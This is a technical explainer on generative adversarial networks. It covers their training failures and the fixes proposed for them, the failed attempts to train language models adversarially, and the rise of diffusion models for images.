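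GANs seem to drop parts of the data because of how they are trained. The mild Jensen-Shannon penalty explains why these gaps can persist, but it is only part of the explanation. Goodfellow points out that GANs also collapse with a modified loss that approximates maximum likelihood, and that they often drop more of the data than minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence would lead them to. In the cat-and-dog example, too, the divergence is lowest when the generator produces both animals equally.

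Goodfellow suggests that the order of the two optimizations matters. The proof assumes that the discriminator fully adapts to each generator. If the generator instead adapts to a fixed discriminator, it does best by producing only the sample with the highest rating. Against the discriminator in the second row of the table, it would produce only dogs, which are rated 0.83. The best discriminator for a dogs-only generator outputs 1 for cats and 0.33 for dogs, so the generator would then switch to producing only cats. Actual training updates both networks in small steps, and nothing ensures that it behaves like the case in the proof rather than this one.

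Experiments on toy data support this account. When the data formed several separate clusters, a GAN produced samples from one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject them. A variant called the unrolled GAN computes how the discriminator would respond over its next few steps and uses the result to update the generator. Looking ahead ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced the problem.

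### Vanishing gradients

Early in training, generated samples are easy to recognize, so the discriminator gives them probabilities close to zero. It computes each probability $D$ by mapping a raw score into the range from 0 to 1, and the gradient of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to that score has size $D$. If $D$ is 0.001, this gradient is also only 0.001, so the generator learns most slowly while its samples are still easy to recognize.

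Goodfellow and colleagues foresaw this and trained the generator to maximize $\log D$ instead. This objective's gradient has size $1-D$, or 0.999 in the same case. Most later GANs used this version, but it has its own problems, which Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) analysed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

They first showed why discriminators so easily tell real images from generated ones. A generator that turns 64 random numbers into an image of 12,288 numbers can produce only images that lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Real images also appear to lie on a thin surface, and two such surfaces almost never coincide over any sizeable area. A perfect discriminator therefore exists, and its output is flat around nearly every sample, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

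To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou froze a GAN's generator at three stages of training and trained a new discriminator against it each time. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked good. With the original loss, the generator's gradients then shrank by orders of magnitude. With the $\log D$ version, the gradients mostly grew and became noisier, and updates based on them made the images worse.

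They also showed that when the discriminator is perfect, the $\log D$ version minimizes $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - 2\,\text{JSD}(p,q)$. For the generator that produces only cats, this is 0.69 − 0.43 = 0.26 nats, so the penalty for dropping half the data is still small under the usual fix for vanishing gradients. The subtracted term even rewards the generator for differing from the real data.

Goodfellow had argued that the discriminator should be strong, because only an optimal discriminator estimates the ratio of $p$ to $q$ correctly, and that vanishing gradients should be fixed by improving the loss rather than weakening the discriminator. Arjovsky and Bottou's results suggest that the $\log D$ loss was not a sufficient improvement.

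### Cycling and the missing progress measure

Ordinary training lowers a single loss, but in a game between two networks, a step that helps one can undo the other's progress. Goodfellow illustrates this with the game $V = xy$, in which one player changes $x$ to lower $V$ and the other changes $y$ to raise it. One can read $x$ as the position of the generator's only sample, with the real data at 0, and $y$ as the slope of a discriminator that scores how fake each position looks. The solution is $x = y = 0$.

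With infinitely small gradient steps, the two players circle the solution forever at the same distance. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, or about 145-fold after 1,000 steps. Real GANs are far more complicated. Goodfellow knew of no proof that they must converge or that they must fail to, but he reported that they often seem to oscillate in a similar way.

$V$ does not show whether a GAN is improving, because it measures each network against an opponent that keeps changing. A language model's loss, by contrast, falls as the model improves, so developers can use it to compare runs and notice failures. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, trained ordinary GANs on photographs of bedrooms and used the discriminator's loss to estimate the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The estimate often stayed near its maximum of 0.69, or rose, while the images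 got better. Researchers had to look at samples to tell whether training was working.

### The Wasserstein loss

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a measure that accounts for distance. Suppose the real data lie on a vertical line and the generated samples on a parallel line a distance $\theta$ away. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.69 whether $\theta$ is 3 or 0.01 and drops to zero only when the lines coincide, so it provides no usable gradient. The likelihood penalty doesn't provide one either, because it is infinite until the lines meet.

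The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance. For the two lines it is simply $\theta$, and it falls steadily as they approach each other. Computing it directly is impractical for images, but an equivalent formula looks much like a GAN:

$$W(p,q) = \max_{\text{slope of } f\, \le\, 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[f(G(z))]$$

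The function $f$, called the critic, replaces the discriminator. It can output any number instead of a probability, but its slope must not exceed 1. In the example, the best critic falls by 1 for each unit of distance from the real line, so the generator always has a direction to follow. Training the critic longer improves the gradient instead of shrinking it toward zero.

In the experiments with bedroom images, the critic's loss tracked image quality, and Arjovsky and colleagues found no sign of mode collapse. Their method also worked with a simplified generator on which ordinary GAN training failed. But to limit the critic's slope, they kept each of its weights between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Tight limits can make gradients vanish in deep networks, while loose ones slow the critic's training. Some training runs also became unstable with high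 learning rates or with Adam, a widely used update rule.

### Limits on the discriminator's slope

Later methods limit the slope more gently. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) introduced WGAN-GP, which adds a penalty whenever the critic's slope differs from 1. Spectral normalization, introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If three layers can each double a difference between two inputs, together they can multiply it by eight. After the division, no layer can enlarge the difference. The method adds little computation and also works with ordinary GAN losses.

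A third approach penalizes any slope in the discriminator. The $R_1$ penalty is proportional to the discriminator's average squared slope at real samples, and $R_2$ does the same at generated ones. Huang and colleagues explain that these penalties suit the end of training better than WGAN-GP's because the discriminator should be flat once the generator matches the data. Any remaining slope pushes the generator away from the solution again.

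In the game $V = xy$, for example, a penalty of $y^2/2$ on the second player's slope turns the circles into inward spirals. With steps of size 0.1, the distance from the solution falls below 1% of its starting value within 100 steps.

### R3GAN and a simpler recipe

By the early 2020s, leading GANs combined such penalties with many special tricks. Huang and colleagues set out to test whether the tricks were necessary. Their model, R3GAN, uses both slope penalties and a relativistic loss, which an earlier paper had introduced in 2018. With $D$ now standing for the discriminator's raw score, the generator minimizes the average of

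$$\log\left(1+e^{\,D(x)-D(G(z))}\right)$$

The relativistic loss depends only on how a generated image scores relative to a real one. An ordinary discriminator may separate all the real images from all the generated ones with a single boundary. The generator can then move every sample just across that boundary wherever it is easiest to cross. Comparing generated images with individual real ones in effect creates a boundary near each real image. Other researchers had proved that this loss has no local minima where the generator omits part of the data, but gradient steps may still fail to reach a good solution. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the relativistic loss alone does not always converge, but that adding either penalty makes it converge from a starting point close enough to the solution.

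They then tested the combinations on the 1,000 digit combinations, using the same small network each time:

| Loss | With $R_1$ only | With $R_1$ and $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Classic GAN loss | Training diverged | 693 of 1,000 combinations |
| Relativistic loss | Training diverged | 1,000 of 1,000 combinations |

The second penalty made training stable, and the relativistic loss restored the missing variety. With $R_1$ alone, training failed because the penalty restrains the discriminator only at real images, and the discriminator's slope at generated images exploded. These failures show that the convergence proof guarantees little in practice, since it applies only near the solution and training never starts there.

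Huang and colleagues tested their changes on photographs of faces, starting from StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2020. They measured quality by FID, which scores how closely a set of generated images matches real ones (lower is better). Removing ten special features from StyleGAN2 raised the FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, but modern convolutional layers then lowered it to 7.05. Most of the improvement over the stripped-down model came from the architecture, which the stable loss left them free to change. After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The new architecture had no self-attention, which they left for later work.

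R3GAN is good evidence that GANs don't need a long list of tricks, at least at moderate scale. Huang and colleagues did not test it on large, varied images or on generating images from text. In 2026, Hyun, Lee and Heo used a similar loss in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* to train GANs in which both networks were transformers. Training still often diverged when they simply enlarged the networks. They got larger models to train by lowering the learning rate in inverse proportion to the network's width, so a network twice as wide used half the rate. The diffusion transformers they used for comparison kept the same settings at every size, though a language model's training can also diverge.

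### No probability formula and one pass per sample

Despite these difficulties, GANs have the advantage of not needing a formula for the probability of a sample. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues point out that this helps little with text, because a language model can easily compute the probability of a sentence. The advantage is much greater for images. Maximum likelihood breaks down if a model gives real images a probability of zero, so image models trained that way typically add random noise to their output to give every possible image a nonzero probability. Arjovsky and colleagues cite an experiment in which the best amount of noise was about a tenth of each pixel's range, enough to blur the picture visibly. GANs don't need this noise, which may be one reason their images are sharp, though Goodfellow considered the full explanation unclear.

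A GAN also produces a whole sample in one pass through the generator, while a language model takes one pass per token. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, mostly took from dozens to 1,000 passes per image in Huang and colleagues' comparisons, although newer versions need only a few.

### The other meaning of "adversarial training"

In computer security and AI safety, "adversarial training" usually means something else: hardening a model against hostile inputs. A tiny change to a photograph, invisible to a person, can make an image classifier give the wrong label. To prevent this, developers search for such changes during training and teach the model to give the right answer anyway:

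$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \text{loss}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is a change to $x$ no larger than $\epsilon$. The equivalent for a chatbot is training on prompts that people or other models wrote to provoke harmful answers.

Adversarial hardening and GAN training are both minimax problems. Hardening makes a model more robust by training it on inputs that an opponent has altered to fool it. GAN training uses the opponent, called the discriminator, to score a generator's outputs. This trains the generator but doesn't make a classifier or chatbot harder to fool.

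Goodfellow worked on both GANs and resistance to hostile inputs, and his tutorial lists the latter as a separate game. *A Survey on Text Generation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (de Rosa and Papa, 2022) conflates the two. It describes how slightly altered inputs mislead models, then presents GANs as an answer to that problem, which GANs were not designed to solve.

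## Why adversarial training did not produce large language models

After GANs succeeded with images, many researchers tried to train language models the same way. Adversarial training seemed to solve two problems they saw with maximum likelihood.

### The case against maximum likelihood

In next-token training, a language model always predicts the next word of a real passage. When it writes, it continues its own text, and one odd word can lead it into a situation absent from training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real text. Samy Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) that early mistakes could quickly lead to more.

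Their remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly gives the model either the real previous token or one it generated itself for each token during training, and the share of generated tokens rises over time. This raised the BLEU score of an LSTM that captioned photographs from 28.8 to 30.6. An LSTM that received only its own tokens from the start scored 11.2.

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) found a flaw in scheduled sampling. Suppose half the training sentences are "cats meow" and half are "dogs bark". If the real sentence is "cats meow" but the model has generated "dogs" as its first word, scheduled sampling trains it to continue "dogs" with "meow". A model that always received its own first word during training would learn to follow either animal with "meow" half the time and "bark" half the time. It would cope better with its mistakes only because it had learned to ignore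 the earlier text.

Huszár blamed the training objective instead, because likelihood doesn't measure how good a model's samples are. A model could match real text perfectly nine times out of ten and write gibberish the tenth time. It would give every real text 90% of the probability it should have, which raises the loss by ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats per text. For a 100-token text, that is only about 0.001 nats per token, although any reader would notice the gibberish.

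He argued that the ideal objective for realistic samples was the reverse divergence, $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which averages over the model's samples instead of the real data. In this example, it is infinite if gibberish never occurs in real text. But nobody knows the true probability of whatever the model writes, which is needed to calculate this divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GANs approximately minimize, lies between the two and should therefore favour realistic samples more than likelihood does.

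Adversarial training appeared to solve both problems, since the generator learns from its own output and the discriminator judges the samples themselves.

### How serious exposure bias is

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is free of errors 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens only 0.004% of the time. Errors must therefore ruin long texts, according to a common argument that *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to Yann LeCun. *Beyond Exponential Decay* disputes this on the grounds that a transformer's errors aren't independent. The model can attend to its earlier output, and in some texts the error rate falls at certain points.

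In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested how serious exposure bias was in a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. The model continued either real passages or its own, each 20 to 60 tokens long. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have continued real passages much better, especially long ones. Scores for quality and diversity were at most about 1% better after real passages, and the gap hardly grew with length. Even after passages with shuffled words, the model soon returned to fairly normal text.

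Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They had a GPT-2 with 117 million weights continue 20,000 openings from Wikipedia, up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the true distribution. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. With ordinary sampling, it was 39% higher than if the model had done as well on its own text as on real text.

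The longer texts may explain part of the disagreement. Arora and colleagues also measured next-token probabilities, whereas most of He and colleagues' scores counted matching runs of words, which could miss a gradual loss of coherence. But the stand-in model was trained only on real text, so its probabilities may be unreliable on strange passages.

Theory suggests that the effect of text length on next-token training depends on how well the model can fit the data. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that next-token training needs no more example texts for long outputs than for short ones if some setting of the model's weights matches the true distribution and the quality score for the whole text has a fixed range. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed that when no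 setting matches exactly, the error can grow in proportion to length, even if another setting of the weights would do much better.

Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that another method avoids this growth, but it requires a min-max optimization, as GANs do, and is impractical to compute. For a simple class of models, they proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do much better than next-token prediction. Likelihood training therefore has a weakness that a method based on whole texts could in principle correct. But the weakness should shrink as models get better at fitting the data, and correcting it may take too much computation.

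Researchers still debate how much exposure bias matters. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that it is still a serious problem when developers train models on example answers, because a model may not detect a mistake in its reasoning and may continue from the flawed step.

### The missing gradient

Adversarial training relies on small changes to a sample, which are possible with pixels but not with words. Suppose a text generator picks "cat" as its next word. The discriminator's gradient may indicate a small change to the vector for "cat", but probably no word matches the changed vector.

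Choosing a word also blocks the gradient from reaching the generator's weights. A small change in those weights might raise the probability of "cat" from 0.60 to 0.61, but the text would usually still contain "cat" and get the same rating. Likelihood training avoids this because, without picking a word, it raises the probability of the actual next word, which changes smoothly with the weights.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got round the obstacle with reinforcement learning. The discriminator's rating of a finished text serves as a reward $R(x)$, and training uses the identity

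$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[R(x)\,\nabla \log q(x)\big]$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that the generator writes text $x$. On the right, the gradient passes through this probability, which is smooth, and the reward is just a number. In practice, the generator writes a batch of texts and training makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward. This is called a policy gradient, and this form of it is REINFORCE.

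The discriminator's single rating of a text doesn't indicate which words were good. SeqGAN therefore estimates a separate reward for each token by having the generator complete the text several times from that point and averaging the ratings. With ten completions per position, a text of 20 tokens requires 190 additional texts. SeqGAN also begins with ordinary likelihood training and uses the discriminator only afterwards.

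To test SeqGAN, Yu and colleagues created artificial data with an LSTM whose weights were random. This "oracle" could calculate the true probability of any sequence, so they scored each generator by how improbable its output was under the oracle, with lower scores being better. After training on 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and a likelihood-trained LSTM 9.04, while random tokens scored 10.31. They also asked 70 experts to tell machine-written Chinese poems from human ones. The experts judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human, compared with 42% of the likelihood-trained model's and 60% of the real poems, though there were only 20 poems of each kind.

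### Keeping text continuous

Other designs avoid REINFORCE by never giving the discriminator a single chosen word. *Neural Language Generation*, a 2020 survey, describes a version of WGAN-GP in which the discriminator receives the generator's probabilities for each character. Real text has a 1 for the actual character and a 0 for every other character. Generated text has fractions such as 0.6 and 0.3, so a discriminator can recognize it without judging the language.

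The Gumbel-softmax trick reduces this difference. It adds random noise to the generator's scores and sharpens the softmax, so that the output is close to a single random choice but still changes smoothly with the scores. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gradients from such methods are less noisy than those from REINFORCE but biased, and that methods using definite words had been more successful.

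A third approach uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a sentence into a vector and then reconstructs it. Junbo Jake Zhao, Yann LeCun and three others proposed such a system in 2017. The GAN only has to produce realistic vectors, which can change by small amounts, and the decoder turns them into sentences. But the decoder still has to learn to produce sentences, normally through likelihood training. Compressing a sentence into a single vector of fixed size also brings back the bottleneck that attention had removed from translation.

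### Temperature and the quality-diversity curve

Several papers introduced more text GANs after SeqGAN, and most reported better samples than likelihood training. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that these comparisons were misleading because they mostly measured quality without diversity. For example, a generator that writes the same highly probable sequence every time gets an excellent score from the oracle.

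Lowering any language model's temperature, a number that divides the scores before the final softmax, trades diversity for quality without further training. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top word approaches 100%.

Caccia and colleagues applied this to the oracle test:

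| Model | Oracle's surprise (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The likelihood model scores worse than every GAN at a sampling temperature of 1 but better than all of them at 0.4. The best score goes to a model that only repeats one sequence. The ranking on this test is therefore weak evidence of which training method is better.

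Measuring diversity as well as quality is not enough to rank two models if each is tested at only one temperature. One model may write better sentences and the other more varied ones, and a different temperature might have reversed the order. Caccia and colleagues sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model writes better text at any chosen level of diversity.

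They then tested the models on news sentences. BLEU here measures how many short runs of words also occur in real news, and self-BLEU how much a model's sentences overlap with one another. These are some of the scores for runs of up to five words:

| Source of the sentences | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 23 | 24 |
| SeqGAN | 9 | 27 |
| RankGAN | 9 | 30 |
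| LeakGAN | 27 | 51 |
| Likelihood model, temperature 0.8 | 32 | 41 |

The likelihood model beat LeakGAN on both quality and diversity. SeqGAN's sentences were more varied than the likelihood model's but much worse, so comparing the two at a single temperature doesn't show which model is better. Across the full range of temperatures, the likelihood model produced better sentences than all the GANs at every level of diversity.

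LeakGAN's output scored higher on BLEU than real news did, which suggests that BLEU is a poor measure of writing quality. Caccia and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two other measures. The first was the probability that a separate language model assigned to the generated sentences. For the second, they trained a new language model on the generated sentences and tested how well it predicted real ones, which it does badly if the generated sentences lack variety. The likelihood model again had the better curve throughout.

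Poor tuning of the GANs is an unlikely explanation. Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN with the most useful features of earlier ones and tried 300 combinations of settings, six times as many as for the likelihood model. The best versions had long likelihood pre-training and very small learning rates, so the adversarial stage changed them little. The variety of the generator's output dropped sharply as soon as that stage began. Much of the improvement reported for text GANs probably came from an effectively lower temperature, obtained with far more effort.

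### ScratchGAN

If pre-training keeps a GAN close to the likelihood solution, a GAN trained without it might find a better one. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried this with ScratchGAN, whose generator and discriminator were both LSTMs.

A generator that starts with random weights produces random strings of words. With a vocabulary of 5,700 words, as in ScratchGAN's news data, there are about $10^{75}$ possible sequences of 20 words, so the generator has practically no chance of writing a sensible sentence by accident. A discriminator that scores only whole sentences would reject everything without indicating what to improve. ScratchGAN's discriminator instead scores the text after every word. If it gives the text so far a probability $D$ of being real, the reward is $2D-1$, which ranges from −1 to 1. Each word's total reward also includes later rewards, which count less the further away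 they are.

Large batches (512 sentences for the news data) helped most because averaging over many samples reduces the noise in REINFORCE's gradient estimates. Training was stable, and none of the 50 runs from different random starting points had mode collapse.

The results were mixed. On news text, ScratchGAN had a perplexity of 154, compared with 42 for a likelihood-trained LSTM and 5,725 for random words. Its loss was therefore 1.3 nats per word higher than the LSTM's. Perplexity favours a model trained to minimize it, so de Masson d'Autume and colleagues also used a version of FID for sentences, which compares a set of generated sentences with a set of real ones using vectors from another network. ScratchGAN did slightly better than the LSTM on this measure, but they had also used it to select the best ScratchGAN, while they selected the LSTM by perplexity. Other scores suggested that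 the LSTM's sentences were more varied.

Neither model produced good text. One of ScratchGAN's sentences began, "Paul have got a fine since the last 24 game". The experiment showed that adversarial training alone can teach a network a lot about language, but it gave no clear reason to prefer that method.

### From a discriminator to a better likelihood

In "Why GANs are overkill for NLP", Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that adversarial training of language models is a roundabout way to maximize likelihood. Their argument starts from the fact that a language model can calculate the probability $q(x)$ of any text. Suppose a discriminator $f$ gives each text a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and let its advantage $a$ be the average score of generated texts minus that of real ones. Then one can build a new model that makes suspicious texts less likely:

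$$q'(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{-a f(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The new model's loss on the real texts is lower by at least $a^2/2$ nats per text. The reduction equals $-\ln Z$ minus $a$ times the average score of real texts. Since $-\ln Z$ is at least $a$ times the average score of generated texts minus $a^2/2$, the reduction is at least $a^2 - a^2/2 = a^2/2$.

Suppose 40% of generated texts contain a clumsy repetition but only 10% of real ones do. A discriminator that outputs 1 for texts with the repetition and 0 for all others has an advantage of 0.3. Then $Z$ is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.741 = 0.896, and the loss falls by 0.109 − 0.030 = 0.079 nats, more than the guaranteed minimum of 0.045. The share of generated texts with the repetition falls to 33%, and further rounds would lower it more.

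The argument also assumes that developers could train the improved model directly. This holds for a network with a softmax output, because the discriminator can become one more input to its last layer, which makes a somewhat larger language model with a lower loss. So if a discriminator can find a flaw, developers could instead train a larger model by maximum likelihood from the start. Conversely, under mild conditions, if one model has a lower loss than another, the ratio of their probabilities provides a discriminator against the worse one.

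The remaining difficulty is that $Z$ is a sum over all possible texts. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid it with a discriminator that compares the real next token with a generated one after the same real passage, so the sum covers only the vocabulary. They prove that repeating this step produces, in a reasonable amount of time, a model whose text such discriminators can hardly tell from real text.

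But this solution weakens the argument against text GANs. The efficient proof covers only discriminators that evaluate the next token after real text, so it doesn't address exposure bias, a main reason for using GANs. The proof for whole texts does address it, but gives no efficient way to compute the improved model. This fits Rohatgi and colleagues' finding that whole-text methods can do better in principle but are hard to compute.

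For images, the argument usually fails at the first premise, because a typical GAN's generator can't calculate the probability of an image. The generator also gives most real images a probability of zero, and reweighting can't change that. There is also no short list of options over which to compute $Z$, unless the model generates the image piece by piece. Image models that generate this way can calculate likelihoods, and the argument applies to them much as it does to text.

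### Small networks and little compute

None of these experiments tested text GANs at near the scale of a modern language model. Most of the generators were LSTMs. ScratchGAN's generators had layers of 256 or 512 units and trained on single sentences for one to five days on one GPU. A GPU of that time could do roughly $10^{13}$ ordinary floating-point operations per second, so even five days at full speed would be about $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues used a compute budget about 3,000 times larger to represent notable models of 2023.

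The likelihood models in these comparisons were also small LSTMs, so the weak architecture doesn't explain why the GANs did worse. But results at one small scale can't rule out that adversarial training improves faster with compute than likelihood training does. In speech, for example, the LSTM beat the transformer at small sizes and lost at larger ones. Transformer GANs also work for images, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues suggested trying stronger architectures for text as a next step.

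Still, scale probably would not have reversed the result. The two complaints about likelihood apply to models that can't fit the data, and larger models fit it better. Scale should therefore reduce the benefit of adversarial training for text and make several of its drawbacks worse.

The most important disadvantage of adversarial training is its weaker training signal. In next-token training, a text of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 corrections, each identifying the right token among tens of thousands. A discriminator that rates the whole text provides only one score. A high score makes all 1,000 tokens more likely, including the bad ones, and only averaging over many texts can separate the good tokens from the bad. Rating every token helps, as ScratchGAN showed, but the ratings come from a network that is still being trained, and they don't identify the right token.

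De Masson d'Autume and colleagues repeat an earlier result that makes this comparison precise. If the reward in REINFORCE is $p(x)/q(x)$, the true probability of a text divided by the generator's, then the average gradient is exactly that of maximum likelihood:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla\log q(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\nabla\log q(x)\big]$$

The left side requires a reward that nobody can calculate and samples that are mostly useless early in training, whereas the right side requires only real text. A learned reward might still help with texts that the training data don't cover, as de Masson d'Autume and colleagues hoped, but that benefit would have to outweigh the disadvantage of needing such a reward and such samples.

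A text GAN would also lose much of the transformer's advantage in training speed, because the generator has to write new samples, one token at a time, throughout training. A generator that writes all the words at once would avoid this. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried one that produced a vector for each word in a single pass, but it didn't work. The discriminator also needs memory and compute, and it must become nearly as capable as a language model to find the remaining flaws as the generator improves.

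Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems is useful despite sparse rewards and slow sampling, but it starts with a model already trained on next-token prediction. Most text GANs also started this way, but their ability to model language would then have come mainly from that maximum-likelihood training.

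## What adversarial training contributed to images, video and sound

Adversarial training suits images better than text because pixel values, unlike words, can change by small amounts. GANs led image generation until about 2021, when diffusion models overtook them. Since then, developers have mostly used adversarial losses to train parts of diffusion systems or to make those systems faster.

### The years when GANs led

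By 2018, the usual measure of progress was FID, which compares real and generated images by passing both through a network trained to recognize objects and comparing the mean and spread of the resulting features. For a single feature, the score is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones have 4 and 2, the score is 1 + 1 = 2. Because the score includes the difference in spread, good images with too little variety get a higher, or worse, score.

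ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of things, was a hard test for GANs. In *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) observed that convolutional GANs drew oceans and skies well but often drew dogs with realistic fur and no clearly defined feet. They suspected that the problem came from convolutions, which need many layers to carry information across a picture. The attention layers in their Self-Attention GAN (SAGAN) treat each position on a grid of image features as a token.

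Attention on a 32 × 32 grid lowered the FID from 22.96 to 18.28. Convolutional blocks with the same number of weights raised it to 27.33, so the extra weights don't explain the gain. On an 8 × 8 grid, attention made no difference, probably because a convolution already covers much of a grid that small.

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, scaled up this design and called the result BigGAN. Using eight times as many images per training step lowered the FID from 18.65 to 12.39, and making the layers 50% wider lowered it to 9.54. But the larger runs were less stable. SAGAN had trained for a million steps without collapsing, while BigGAN collapsed after 732,000 steps with the larger batches and after about 295,000 with the wider layers as well. Brock and colleagues used the weights saved just before each collapse.

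The $R_1$ penalty on the discriminator's slope could prevent collapse, but at its usual strength it lowered the Inception Score, a measure of image quality, by 45%. Even the weakest penalty that worked lowered the score by 20%. The discriminator had also memorized its training images. It correctly classified more than 98% of those images but only 50% to 55% of photographs it had not seen, which is no better than guessing.

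StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), did best on narrower subjects such as faces. A small network first turns the random numbers into a "style", which adjusts every layer of the generator instead of entering only at the first layer. According to *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022), this made the generator's inputs easier to interpret and gave an FID of 4.40 on a standard set of faces.

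### How diffusion models overtook them

To train a diffusion model, software mixes an image with random noise $\epsilon$ at a random strength $t$. The network receives the mixture $x_t$ and has to predict the noise, with the squared error as its loss:

$$L = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon\|^2$$

To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step.

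Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, compared such a model with BigGAN-deep, the strongest version of BigGAN. In their results for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble something the model generates:

| Model | Steps | FID | Precision | Recall |
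|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 1 | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion | 250 | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion with guidance | 250 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion with guidance | 25 | 5.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Without guidance, the diffusion model had the worse FID. Guidance uses a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, to push each step towards pictures that clearly belong to the requested class. At strength $s$, it multiplies the probability of an image by the classifier's probability for the class raised to the power $s$. Suppose the classifier assigns the class "corgi" a probability of 0.9 for one picture and 0.6 for another. Guidance then raises the probability of the first picture relative to the second by a factor of 1.5 at strength 1, and by a factor of 58 at strength 10. Raising the strength reduces variety and improves quality, as lowering the temperature does in a language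 model. BigGAN already had such a control, and Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that lacking one was part of the reason diffusion models had lagged behind.

"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" gave less refined architecture as another reason diffusion models had trailed GANs. Using self-attention at three resolutions instead of one improved its network's FID by about 0.7. Resizing blocks taken from BigGAN improved it by 1.2, so part of the diffusion model's success came from GAN research.

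Diffusion models are easier to scale mainly because their training target, the noise added to each image, is known exactly and doesn't change as the model improves. A GAN's generator, by contrast, learns from a discriminator that is also changing. The diffusion loss also covers every training image, so it is higher if the model fails to learn some kinds of picture, whereas a GAN can leave them out with little penalty. Dhariwal and Nichol found that BigGAN-deep's samples lacked single flamingos and close-ups of ostrich heads, which their own diffusion model produced. Finally, a diffusion model can generate a picture over hundreds of passes, each of which solves an easier problem.

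GANs remained faster than diffusion models. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that StyleGAN-XL, with 166 million weights, did about as well as DiT, a diffusion transformer with 675 million, and concluded that GANs offered the better balance of quality and efficiency. However, Hyun and colleagues point out that StyleGAN-XL's discriminator used features learned from ImageNet labels, which improve FID, a standard image-quality score, more than they improve the images themselves.

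### Adversarial losses in autoencoders

In most image-generation systems, an autoencoder first compresses each picture, the generator learns to produce the compressed version, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the result into pixels. The autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, which many research models also use, reduces a 256 × 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096.

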